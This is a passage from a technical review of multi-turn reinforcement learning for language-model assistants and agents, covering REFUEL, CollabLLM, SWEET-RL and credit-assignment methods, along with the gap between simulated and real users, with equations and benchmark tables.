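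Wu, Galley and colleagues then had 201 people write documents with an assistant. CollabLLM raised their satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. The study compared it only with the untrained model, with and without the prompt, so the gains show that the training helped, but not that looking ahead was better than rewarding each reply. On a separate set of questions, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% before training, but answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%.

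Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, also treated multi-turn training as a game with a Nash equilibrium, but came closer to the opposite conclusion from Shani and colleagues. They assumed a preference at every turn and proved that an improved algorithm can get within $\epsilon$ of equilibrium in a number of updates proportional to $1/\epsilon$, compared with $1/\epsilon^2$ for earlier methods. In practice, their two algorithms compared only the immediate replies. These raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's score on the conversation benchmark MT-Bench-101 from 6.22 out of 10 to 6.74 and 6.78, while the best method that compared whole conversations reached 6.58. Using the rest of the conversation to value each reply helped slightly in the first two rounds of training and made almost no difference by the third.

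The benchmark probably explains much of this. Li and colleagues class the MT-Bench family as largely static tests, where a clarifying question never gets an answer and a turn can do little to improve later turns. Judging each reply separately should work well in such conversations, so the result is weak evidence about teaching or selling.

When replies do affect later turns, recent studies disagree about how to combine the two kinds of signal. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to use software tools. The model scored 35.6 on multi-turn tasks when trained with a reward for the whole sequence and 33.0 with a reward for each turn, though the paper calls its turn-level design naive. *MICA* (2026), on emotional support, mixes each turn's return over the rest of the conversation with immediate rewards compared across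 a group, and worked best when the return had a weight of 0.5 to 0.7.

*Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) describes a voice model that can call tools and is trained using GRPO with rewards at three levels. The training system compares complete conversations by their final outcomes and, to help with credit assignment, also compares single decisions and continuations from important intermediate points. At each of these points, it saves the dialogue and the database, then samples several continuations, much as DDO branches off from the middle of a successful attempt.

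## Long chats with a simulated user: training on the model's own history

When preference data compare only the last replies of conversations, a common shortcut is to treat everything before those replies as one long prompt, so that DPO and ordinary RLHF work unchanged. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) note in *Regressing the Relative Future* that DPO's inventors did this with Anthropic's multi-turn dialogues.

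The shortcut ignores how the model's own replies shape the conversation. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maths tutor that makes a small logical error in its first turn. The student objects or gets confused, and the tutor has to continue with its own mistake in the history. In training, it only continued from logs in which the earlier turns were correct, so it never practised correcting its own mistakes. This is covariate shift, and the training loss can be low despite it. Having the current model write a new final reply helps little if the earlier turns still come from the logs.

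### How REFUEL works

Gao and colleagues' method, REFUEL, trains the model on conversations it has produced itself. In each round, the current model talks with a simulated user. REFUEL then picks one turn at random and has the model write a second reply to the same history. Both versions of the conversation continue to the end, and a reward model scores each in full. Training shifts probability between the two replies in proportion to the difference in score.

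The derivation starts from the same KL-penalised objective as DPO, applied to one turn. Let $Q_i(h,a)$ be the expected final score if the model gives reply $a$ after history $h$ and then continues as the current policy $\pi_i$. The next policy should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q_i(h,a)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid h)\,\|\,\pi_i(\cdot\mid h)\big)$$

The reference policy here is the model at the start of the round. Rearranging the exact solution, as in DPO, gives

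$$Q_i(h,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_{i+1}(a\mid h)}{\pi_i(a\mid h)} + \beta\log Z(h)$$

The two replies $a$ and $a'$ follow the same history, so subtracting one equation from the other cancels $Z(h)$. Unlike DPO on whole conversations, this needs no assumption about how random the user's replies are.

Nobody knows the true Q-values, but the score of a conversation played out from a reply is correct on average. That is enough for a least-squares fit, because its solution is the mean of the noisy targets. If $\tau$ and $\tau'$ are the two finished conversations, the loss is

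$$\Big(\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi(a\mid h)}{\pi_i(a\mid h)} - \log\frac{\pi(a'\mid h)}{\pi_i(a'\mid h)}\Big] - \big[r(\tau)-r(\tau')\big]\Big)^2$$

Gao and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.01 in the first round (they write it as $1/\eta$ with $\eta = 100$). If the first conversation scores 0.01 higher than the second, the target for the bracket on the left is 1, and the odds of the first reply against the second should rise by a factor of about 2.7. DPO would use only the fact that the first conversation scored higher.

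REFUEL can identify a good reply in a bad conversation without a critic, because it compares two replies to the same history, and the history's contribution is present in both scores. The comparison is noisy, however. Each reply gets only one continuation, so a lucky question from the simulated user three turns later can decide which reply scores higher.

REFUEL generates new pairs with the current model in every round. This should keep its labels from going out of date, which Shani and colleagues suspected had happened to theirs.

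### What the theory guarantees

Suppose the regression has a mean squared error of at most $\epsilon$ on the model's own conversations. After $N$ rounds with conversations of $T$ turns, at least one of the policies satisfies

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_i) \le O\Big(\frac{T}{\sqrt N} + T\sqrt{C_h\,C_a\,\epsilon}\Big)$$

where $J$ is the expected score and $\pi^*$ is any policy that the training data cover. Coverage means that two ratios stay finite. $C_h$ is the largest factor by which $\pi^*$ is more likely than the training policies to reach some history, and $C_a$ is the same for single replies. If a better assistant would open with a clarifying question and the model in training almost never asks one, $C_a$ is enormous and the guarantee is worth little. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this type don't explore strategically, so they can't promise to find the best possible policy.

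The theorem assumes that training starts from a uniformly random policy, and the hidden constant grows with the number of possible replies. For the two rounds that Gao and colleagues ran in their main experiment, the bound is too loose to rule anything out. The second term is more useful, since it is small only if the regression is accurate in situations that a good policy would reach.

### The five-turn experiment

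Llama-3-8B was the model being trained, and Llama-3.1-70B played the user. Conversations started from prompts in UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning problems and general instructions, and lasted up to five turns. GPT-4 compared each trained model's conversations with those of the original Llama-3-8B on 500 test prompts.

The main baselines are DPO and REBEL. REBEL, a single-turn method from the same group, fits differences in reward the way REFUEL does. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won at each turn. A "logged" history comes from the dataset, and an "own" history comes from the current model's conversation with the simulated user. All the trained models in the table wrote new replies during training.

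| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, no further training | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no further training | 57.8 | 57.8 | 52.4 | 55.2 | 54.0 | 55.4 |
| DPO, last reply, logged history | 56.2 | 51.0 | 51.6 | 50.6 | 48.8 | 51.6 |
| DPO, any turn, logged history | 57.4 | 54.6 | 51.6 | 50.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
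| DPO, last reply, own history | 56.8 | 52.2 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 53.7 |
| REBEL, last reply, logged history | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| REBEL, any turn, logged history | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| REBEL, last reply, own history | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL, first round | 54.6 | 53.6 | 57.8 | 56.2 | 59.4 | 56.3 |
| REFUEL, second round | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

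Training on logged replies as well as logged histories gave the worst results. DPO averaged 45.8% and REBEL 46.7%, both slightly below the model's average before training.

REFUEL leads the other trained models from the third turn on. It trails most of them at the first turn, which makes sense for a method that gives up some immediate reward for later gains. Gao and colleagues emphasise that the 8B model overtook the 70B one in long conversations. Its lead was 3 to 4 points at turns 4 and 5, and each win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The 70B model was far ahead at the first two turns and on average. Llama-3.1-8B, a newer release of the same size, came within 1.2 points of REFUEL's average without this training.

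The baselines with logged histories were also trained on shorter conversations, because few logged conversations are long. Only about 3% of their training examples had five turns, compared with 20% for REFUEL, which may partly explain their weakness at late turns. REBEL on its own histories had the same mix of lengths as REFUEL and differed mainly in not accounting for what came after the trained reply. REFUEL beats it by nearly 5 points at turns 3 and 4 but by only about 1 at turn 5, which is reasonable evidence that accounting for later turns helps. Training on the model's own history plausibly helps too, but this experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of conversation length.

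In a second experiment, the user's questions came from existing datasets, so they did not depend on the model's answers. REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons with the original model on Anthropic's dialogues and 79.6% on UltraInteract, while the best baselines won 80.2% and 73.4%. However, 59% of the UltraInteract conversations in this experiment had only one turn and 0.3% had five, so the result is weak evidence about long chats.

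Gao and colleagues also observe that REFUEL's model builds on its earlier answers, whereas the baselines tend to restart the calculation at every turn. In their sample conversation, REFUEL's model is more concise, but it begins with an error, converting 7 m 77 cm to 877 cm instead of 777 cm.

### Going back to an earlier turn

REFUEL's pairs require more generated text than ordinary preference pairs. When conversation lengths and turns are drawn uniformly, as in the main experiment, each pair takes on average five replies from the model and three messages from the simulated user, but only two of the replies are used for training. Gao and colleagues still needed only about two hours of training per round on eight high-end graphics processors.

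They call returning to an earlier turn "trivially achievable" in text generation, since it only requires feeding the model the first part of the transcript again. This is true when the transcript is the entire state, as it is with a simulated user. But a website that has already taken an order may not be able to return to its earlier state, and a person who has read one answer can't respond as if they had not.

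*Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a way around this. The method collects conversations from the deployed model, uses an estimated Q-function to score new candidate replies without generating the rest of the conversation, then deploys the improved model and repeats. It therefore relies on the estimate that REFUEL was designed to avoid, and its guarantee of steady improvement assumes the estimate is exact.

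Another option is to do less simulation. In *DRIFT*, Mu, Lin and colleagues (2026) sample conversations once from a fixed reference policy, then fine-tune the model on them, weighting each by how well it turned out (filtered imitation is a cruder version, with weights of one and zero). They report results as good as or better than those of multi-turn reinforcement learning, with roughly the computation of ordinary fine-tuning. The histories still come from the reference policy, so they may stop matching those the model would produce as training changes it.

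CollabLLM's reward estimates much the same quantity as REFUEL's Q-value. It covers only the next few turns, which saves computation but misses any later benefit, and it averages several continuations, which reduces noise. The simulated users differ more. REFUEL's was instructed to pretend to be the user and ask the next question, and had no goal of its own. CollabLLM's, played by GPT-4o-mini, had a hidden goal, such as ending up with a particular article.

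Gao and colleagues did not test REFUEL with people. In CollabLLM's test, Amazon Mechanical Turk workers wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement over at least eight turns and rated the interaction every three turns. The untrained model's ratings fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while CollabLLM's rose. Ratings also rose when the untrained model was prompted to ask questions, so training can't be the whole reason people stayed interested, but people finished 15.6% sooner with CollabLLM than with the prompted model. One participant complained that it asked for information they had already given.

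### How simulated users differ from people

All these methods depend on the simulated user behaving somewhat like a real one. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured the difference on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. A language model normally plays the customer, and a program checks the final state of the database. They had 451 people play the customer in the same 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent, and compared them with 31 simulated users. GPT-4o is a typical case:

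| Share of the user's messages that... | People | GPT-4o as user |
|---|---|---|
| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated users also tend to supply all the details at once, whereas a person might just ask for help with a return. Most of the general-purpose models therefore made the agent's job easier. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. On a 100-point realism index, groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulated user scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, and a prompt based on the study's findings lowered GPT-5-mini's score from 70.9 to 64.6.

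Language models also gave generous ratings. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale, although it was slightly stricter than people about whether the task had succeeded. The program's judgements also matched people's poorly. Of the conversations the program marked as failures, people rated 70.6% as successes, and of those it marked as successes, people rated 33% as failures or only partial successes. People may have been wrong in some of these cases, since a customer can't see whether the agent changed the right record.

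In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the model that plays the customer moved GPT-4o's success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then had people in four countries play the customer in 18 of the tasks. In the United States, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and human success rates was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

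They also report that simulation underestimates success on the hardest tasks and overestimates it on moderately difficult ones. Chance may explain some of that, because they sorted tasks by the agent's results in five simulated runs. A task that the agent failed all five times will often go better on a new attempt, whoever plays the customer.

### What an unrealistic user does to training

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained the same 3-billion-parameter assistant with GRPO against different simulated users, keeping everything else fixed. One was a 14-billion-parameter model instructed to play a user. Another was that model fine-tuned on the user's side of WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT models. The first two columns of results are judges' scores out of 100, and the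 last comes from a study with 283 people.

| Assistant trained with | Score with role-playing user | Score with fine-tuned user | Wins over untrained assistant, with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training against the role-playing user raised the score with that user by 20 points but made no detectable difference to people. An evaluation with only the role-playing user would have missed this lack of improvement for people. The gap between assistants also widened as conversations with the fine-tuned user got longer, as would be expected from covariate shift.

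Using a larger role-playing model as the simulated user did not help significantly. On WildBench, a test built from real conversations, assistants trained against role-playing users with 14 and 32 billion parameters beat the untrained assistant 60.0% and 63.3% of the time. With fine-tuned users of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rates were 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0%. The two kinds of training did not differ significantly on mathematics and coding, perhaps because success there depends mostly on solving the problem.

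Training with a role-playing user improved CollabLLM's results with real people, so such users can be useful for training, at least when the reward also checks the result against a known target. The two human studies also differed. Suh and colleagues showed people two replies side by side and continued from the preferred one, so each assistant often worked from a history that the other had partly written. This could hide some of the difference between the assistants in long conversations.

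Wang and colleagues treat the simulator's errors as a second source of shift, alongside the model's own. Their bound on the resulting gap between simulated and real performance grows with the square of the conversation's length, like Ross and Bagnell's for imitation. Their results with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model show how much the simulator can matter:

| Training | Document editing (similarity to target) | Mathematics (accuracy, %) |
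|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3 |
| Logged histories | 33.8 | 85.0 |
| Live conversations, prompted simulator | 26.1 | 89.3 |
| Live conversations, fine-tuned simulator | 34.6 | 91.5 |

With the prompted simulator, training on the model's own conversations improved performance in mathematics but badly hurt it in document editing. Wang and colleagues blame simulators that accept wrong answers or give away the right ones. They describe their fine-tuned simulator as aligned with human behaviour, but it learned from conversations in which another language model, Qwen3-235B, played the user. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of simulator matters, but not that the fine-tuned one behaves more like a human user.

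A simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages often drifts from its assigned task. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) adds reinforcement learning that rewards staying on task and sounding natural, using a second model that is continually trained to tell simulated conversations from real ones. Its simulator, UserLM-2.0, produced valid conversations for 46.2% of tasks. The best earlier simulator, apparently the 14-billion-parameter model from Suh and colleagues' study, did so for 14.1%, even though people had preferred the assistant trained against it.

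*MIMESIS* (2026) trains simulated users on 13 kinds of realistic behaviour. This raised their score on a τ-bench realism index from 73.9 to 80.2, and they remained cooperative when the scenario called for nothing unusual. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) has the simulated user rate each of the assistant's replies from the user's point of view and uses those ratings as the reward. Small assistants trained on these ratings satisfied more of WildBench's checklist items than those trained with an external judge, and the training took less computation. However, WildBench supplies every turn before the last reply, so a higher score doesn't show that an assistant is better at continuing a conversation that includes its own earlier replies.

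## Coding with a simulated partner: three methods on the same data

REFUEL needs a partner for every training conversation. A human partner would have to take part in thousands of conversations with a partly trained model. In *SWEET-RL*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) instead studied agents that learn only from stored conversations. They trained the same model on the same conversations with three methods: filtered imitation, DPO on pairs of whole conversations, and their own method, SWEET-RL, which scores each turn.

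### Ten rounds, then ten tests

The ColBench benchmark mostly tests how well an agent finds out what somebody wants. In its main task, the agent receives a Python function's signature and a one-sentence description that omits details such as how to treat edge cases. It can exchange up to ten rounds of messages with a partner simulated by Llama-3.1-70B. The partner sees the reference code and answers questions briefly in plain language, but writes no code. The agent then submits a function of up to 50 lines and receives a reward of 1 if it passes all ten hidden unit tests, and 0 otherwise.

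In one test task, the function decides whether a government should recognise a tribe. The agent learned which three documents the function should check for by asking the simulated partner. The reference code also sets a minimum ancestry ratio of 0.25, but the partner replied that it wasn't sure of the figure.

Still, both models did much better when they could ask questions first than when they had to write the function at once. Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on the test tasks rose from 6.9% to 22.4%, and GPT-4o's rose from 16.2% to 40.4%.

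Llama-3.1-70B also wrote the functions and their tests, for 10,000 training tasks and 1,000 test tasks. The untrained 8B model made 15,000 attempts for the stored data. If its success rate was the same as on the test tasks, about 3,400 succeeded.

In a second task, the agent writes a web page instead of a function. The partner compares the agent's page with the reference page and describes the differences. The score is the similarity between images of the two pages.

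### Giving each turn a score

In whole-attempt DPO, a failure counts against the good questions that came before it. With enough data, these errors average out, because good questions appear more often in successes than in failures. But variation from the other turns obscures each turn's effect, so longer attempts need more data.

Credit assignment estimates that effect directly, usually as the turn's advantage. If the agent would succeed 30% of the time from some point, and a question raises that to 45%, the question has an advantage of +0.15. CollabLLM estimated something similar by simulating how conversations would continue, and GiGPO by comparing actions taken from the same state. SWEET-RL trains a critic with access to the reference solution, which the agent never sees. This access can help the critic recognise that a question matters, such as when the agent asks whether a list may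 contain duplicates and the reference code depends on the answer.

The critic is itself a language model, and its score for a turn comes from its token probabilities:

$$A_\theta(h_t,a_t,c) = \frac{1}{L_t}\sum_{l=1}^{L_t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l \mid h_t, a_t^{<l}, c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^l \mid h_t, a_t^{<l}, c)}$$

Here $c$ is the reference solution, $L_t$ is the number of tokens in the agent's output $a_t$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the critic before training. A turn scores well if training has raised the probability that the critic, which is given the reference solution, assigns to the turn's tokens.

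The first stage trains this critic on pairs of whole attempts at the same task, a better one $\tau^+$ and a worse one $\tau^-$:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t}A_\theta(h_t^+,a_t^+,c) - \beta\sum_{t}A_\theta(h_t^-,a_t^-,c)\Big)$$

Without $c$ and the division by length, this is the whole-attempt DPO loss that Song and colleagues used. The critic is in effect a DPO-trained agent that can see the reference answer.

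Zhou and colleagues justify using totals by showing that, if the history, the action and the solution together determine the partner's reply, the advantages in an attempt add up to its reward minus the value of the starting position. Both attempts start from the same position, so this value cancels when their totals are compared. The published proof omits the value, which does not affect the result. The requirement that the reply be fully determined resembles the condition Xiong and colleagues needed for multi-turn DPO, and a partner that samples its replies meets it only approximately.

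However, the loss constrains only the totals. A single pair doesn't show which turn made the difference, so the critic has to learn this from regularities across many pairs.

In the second stage, the agent writes 16 candidate replies at each turn of the stored conversations, and the critic ranks them. DPO then trains the agent to prefer a random reply from the top half to a random one from the bottom half. As in REFUEL, both replies follow the same history. This stage needs no simulated partner, but covariate shift remains because the histories still come from the stored conversations.

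A critic with hidden information may reward luck. If the agent skips the question and guesses a ratio of 0.25, the critic may score the guess highly because the hidden information shows it is right. Zhou and colleagues prove that such luck averages out in the policy gradient, the basic update behind PPO and GRPO, because the informed advantage equals the ordinary one when averaged over all the solutions that fit what the agent has seen. The proof assumes exact advantages and does not strictly cover DPO on ranked replies, but the same reasoning suggests that blind guesses will be ranked low on other tasks about as often as they should be.

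Without the division by $L_t$, the agent's replies got shorter and shorter, and its success rate ended at 3.6%. A likely reason is that DPO-style training tends to lower the probability of both replies in a pair. If the average token's log-ratio is −0.01, a 20-token reply totals −0.2 and a 200-token reply totals −2, so the short reply ranks higher whatever it contains.

### What each method gained

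The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, with GPT-4o for comparison. For web pages, the last column shows how often the model's page came closer to the reference than GPT-4o's.

| Training | Unit tests passed (%) | Functions passing all ten (%) | Web pages, wins over GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 22.4 | 33.8 |
| Filtered imitation | 40.9 | 28.2 | 38.6 |
| DPO on whole attempts | 48.0 | 34.4 | 42.8 |
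| SWEET-RL | 56.8 | 40.4 | 48.2 |
| GPT-4o, no training on the task | 54.6 | 40.4 | 50.0 |

The success rate on functions rises by about six points at each step, or roughly three standard errors if the results are independent. The standard error doesn't include variation between training runs. The web-page results follow the same pattern but are less certain, because there were only 500 test pages.

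Zhou and colleagues observed that filtered imitation often led the model to memorise solutions to the training tasks, which helps little when every test function is new. This happened less with DPO, which they attribute to its use of failed attempts to make the model less likely to repeat what went wrong.

SWEET-RL's lead over DPO may come from using the reference solutions as well as the stored attempts, from training the agent on fresh replies by the current model, or both. When Zhou and colleagues hid the reference solutions from the critic, success fell to 31.2%, below DPO's 34.4%. In this experiment, then, scoring turns separately helped only when the critic had access to information that the agent lacked.

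The form of the critic's score also mattered. Using a number predicted by a new output layer, instead of token probabilities, led to 36.2%. In a separate test, different critics chose among several candidate replies at each turn for an untrained agent, and SWEET-RL's critic chose best. An untrained Llama-3.1-8B judge helped only a little, even when given the reference, because length and formatting easily skewed its judgments. A critic trained to predict the chance of success also did worse than SWEET-RL's. In one example, it gave a confusingly worded second-round reply a 97% chance of leading to success.

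The critic also needs enough data to be useful. With 3,000 stored samples, DPO on whole attempts did better than SWEET-RL, but SWEET-RL overtook it as the data grew. Someone with a small collection of attempts might reasonably skip the critic.

### When the data come from a weaker model

Zhou and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-70B on the attempts that the 8B model had made:

| Training of the 70B model | Unit tests passed (%) | Functions passing all ten (%) |
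|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0 | 35.0 |
| Filtered imitation | 45.5 | 31.9 |
| DPO on whole attempts | 56.7 | 41.8 |
| SWEET-RL | 60.2 | 45.6 |

Filtered imitation lowered the larger model's score by 3.1 points. The drop is only about one and a half standard errors, but it makes sense. The filter removes the 8B model's failed attempts, but the successful ones still reflect its way of working, including vague questions that happened not to matter. Imitation makes every word the 8B model wrote in those attempts more likely, and what the 70B model would have done less likely.

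The 8B model wrote both sides of each preference pair. Its habits appear in both the winner and the loser, so their effects largely cancel, leaving the differences that separate success from failure. A stronger model can learn from those differences without adopting the 8B model's style. SWEET-RL depends even less on how the 8B model writes, because the agent learns from its own candidate replies.

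### Online training on the same benchmark

ColBench suits SWEET-RL because every task comes with a reference solution. Many real requests have none, and a person who asks for a program usually couldn't write the finished version in advance. The doubts about simulated users also apply, because the partner is a language model.

Zhou and colleagues deliberately left out PPO and other online methods, arguing that live collaboration with people costs too much. But their partner is a simulator, so the agent could interact with it as often as needed. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, tested online methods in this setting, with Qwen2.5-7B as the agent and GPT-4o-mini as the partner. The untrained agent succeeded on 14.0% of ColBench's functions. Two existing online methods that reward whole attempts raised this to about 35%, and InfoPO's method raised it to 42.6%. GPT-4.1 reached 40.3%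 without training.

InfoPO rewards a turn according to how much the user's reply changes the probability of the agent's next output. It computes that probability twice, once with the real reply in the history and once with the reply replaced by "No information found". The difference, averaged over tokens, is the turn's reward, so a question gets about zero if its answer doesn't affect the next output. The method adds this reward to the outcome advantage and gives it more weight when all the attempts at a task have the same outcome, as happened in 31% of the agent's first groups of attempts on ColBench. It doesn't use a reference solution to score turns, though the simulated partner still reads one.

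The 42.6% result shows that online training is practical on this benchmark and that excluding it left out a serious competitor. It doesn't establish that online training beats SWEET-RL, which scored 40.4%, because the agents and partners differ. A related method in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) assigns credit to each turn based on the simulated user's reactions. On collaborative tasks such as travel planning, it raised the delivery rate by 5.5 points for an 8B model and 2.2 points for a 14B model, compared with a matched version that used only the outcome.

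### Credit assignment in 2026

Work on the problem has grown quickly. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, counts 56 core methods for language models between January 2024 and July 2026. Many of them build on GRPO and are meant to fix two faults described in *ProCAP* (2026). GRPO gives every turn in an attempt the same credit, and it gives no credit when all the attempts in a group have the same outcome.

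Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, keep SWEET-RL's use of the known answer and drop the trained critic. Their agents search for short facts. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the starting model reads the transcript $S_k$, and the method records how probable that model finds the correct answer $y^*$. The distance still to go, and the credit for the next call, are

$$d_k = \epsilon - \frac{1}{|y^*|}\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^* \mid S_k), \qquad \delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

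with $\epsilon = 0.1$. The ratio makes late progress count. If the average log-probability rises from −5.1 to −5.0, the call earns 0.02, but a rise from −0.2 to −0.1 earns 0.41. Over a whole attempt these credits add up to a total that depends only on the first and last transcripts, so an agent can't collect more by adding pointless searches.

A search often returns only a list of links, and the evidence appears when the agent opens one. TRACE therefore averages each call's credit with that of the next two, using weights of about 0.41, 0.33 and 0.26. This gives the search some credit, but the credits no longer add up exactly. TRACE then multiplies the averaged credit by 0.2 and adds it to GRPO's outcome advantage. Because the turn credit does not depend on other attempts, the agent can still learn from a group in which all eight attempts fail.

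Across four search benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 29.5 with GRPO and 34.0 with TRACE. A 30-billion-parameter model averaged 32.5 with GRPO and 38.1 with TRACE. Each result comes from a single training run. Looking too far ahead removed the benefit. With the longest window, the smaller model scored 28.9 on one benchmark, compared with 30.0 for GRPO alone. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may not suit long outputs. A patch across several files can be written correctly in many ways, and a good search of the code need not make one particular patch more probable.

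Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, have the agent nominate its own important turns. When the context fills up, the agent writes a summary to replace it and cites the earlier turns that supplied key evidence. It cites again at the end. Left unchecked, an agent could cite everything, so the method compares citations across the group, treating two searches as the same turn if they return mostly the same documents. The comparison sets a weight that multiplies the GRPO advantage:

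| Attempt | Who cites a matching turn | Effect on the cited turn |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | At least two successes, no failures | Largest extra credit |
| Succeeded | This success only | Some extra credit |
| Succeeded | Also at least one failure | No extra credit |
| Failed | At least two failures, no successes | Heavier penalty |
| Failed | Any other case | Ordinary penalty |

The weight multiplies the advantage, which is zero when every attempt in a group fails, so such a group still provides no training signal. Self-Credit therefore fixes only the first of GRPO's two problems, but it needs neither a second model nor a known answer for scoring turns.

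The method depends heavily on the checks against other attempts. An 8-billion-parameter model trained without them, with all cited turns rewarded, scored 28.9% on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents. An agent that wrote summaries but had no turn credit scored 32.1%, and the full method scored 40.6%. Without the heavier penalties, the score was 26.5%, because the agent searched excessively and did not settle on an answer.

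Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, went back to a learned critic, which estimates the final reward before every token. In one search agent's training run, they found that differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variation in these estimates within an attempt. They therefore pass credit backwards turn by turn. If $V_t$ is the estimate at the start of turn $t$,

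$$A_t = V_{t+1} - V_t + \lambda A_{t+1}$$

with $\lambda = 0.8$, and with the actual reward replacing $V_{t+1}$ on the last turn. PPO normally applies such a discount at every token, so credit fades faster through a wordy turn than a brief one. Here it fades once per turn. A second step moves credit among the tokens of a turn without changing their average, much as VETTA does. The method also computes PPO's clipped ratio for a whole turn at a time.

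All three studies report results on BrowseComp-Plus. The middle column shows the closest baseline without the new turn credit: GRPO for TRACE, the agent with summaries for Self-Credit, and ordinary PPO for Multiscale Policy Optimization.

| Method and model size | GRPO, outcome reward only | Nearest comparison | With the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE, 4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 35.6 |
| TRACE, 30B | 36.4 | 36.4 | 42.6 |
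| Self-Credit, 8B | 27.7 | 32.1 | 40.6 |
| Self-Credit, 32B | 33.3 | 36.9 | 47.0 |
| Multiscale Policy Optimization, 4B | 39.3 | 40.9 | 48.1 |
| Multiscale Policy Optimization, 30B | 41.8 | 45.2 | 50.3 |

The gains over the nearest comparison range from about 5 to 10 points. The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the training data and test questions differ. Yin and colleagues tested on only 83 questions, so their 8.5-point gain with the smaller model amounts to about seven questions, averaged over three seeds. Ren and colleagues' scores for their untrained models are also consistent with a test set of 83 questions. They chose the best checkpoint from each run, which inflates the scores of every trained model in their comparison, and they trained each ablation setting only once.

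The evidence is less clear on how finely to divide the credit. When Ren and colleagues gave all the tokens in a turn the same credit, the 4B model scored 41.8, barely above PPO, so most of the gain depended on the token-level step. *ProCredit* (2026) instead reports that credit per turn beat credit per token by 8.3 points with a 4B model and 3.6 with a 9B model. But its token version only spread each turn's reward across the tokens by position. Multiscale Policy Optimization has a critic's estimate for every token, which may be why the finer division helped there.

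All of these scores are indirect. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of a few turns by experiment. A language model compares successful and failed attempts and proposes a stretch of at most four turns that may have decided the outcome. The current agent then makes eight fresh attempts from just before the stretch and eight from just after it. If the success rate is higher from the later point, those turns receive the difference as a bonus.

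This raised a 4B model's average score across ALFWorld, WebShop and a search task from 60.1 with GRPO to 64.4. GRPO scored 59.8 when given the same number of extra attempts, so extra practice does not explain the gain. The choice of turns also mattered, since random stretches gave lower scores on all three tasks. But eight attempts on each side is a small sample. If a stretch made no difference and the agent succeeded a quarter of the time from either side, the stretch would still earn a bonus by chance in about 39% of cases. The method also has to restore the environment to an earlier state, which SWEET-RL does not need to do because it works from stored text.

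## Phones and websites: when a model judges success

ColBench uses hidden unit tests to check whether a function works. No comparable test exists for an agent that looks up a restaurant's menu on a phone, because the answer appears somewhere on a screen that the restaurant can redesign at any time. Writing a separate check for every task or having a person watch every attempt is impractical when there are thousands of attempts. Researchers have therefore used another model to judge whether each attempt succeeded.

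### DigiRL: choosing which steps to copy

In *DigiRL*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to operate Android phones. The tasks came from Android in the Wild, a dataset of instructions with human demonstrations. Some required finding information, such as a burger chain's menu, and others required searching a shopping site and selecting the first result. The agent saw the last two screenshots and could tap, swipe, type or press a button. Up to 64 emulated phones ran in parallel on the real internet, where the agent encountered pop-up advertisements, login requests and half-loaded pages.

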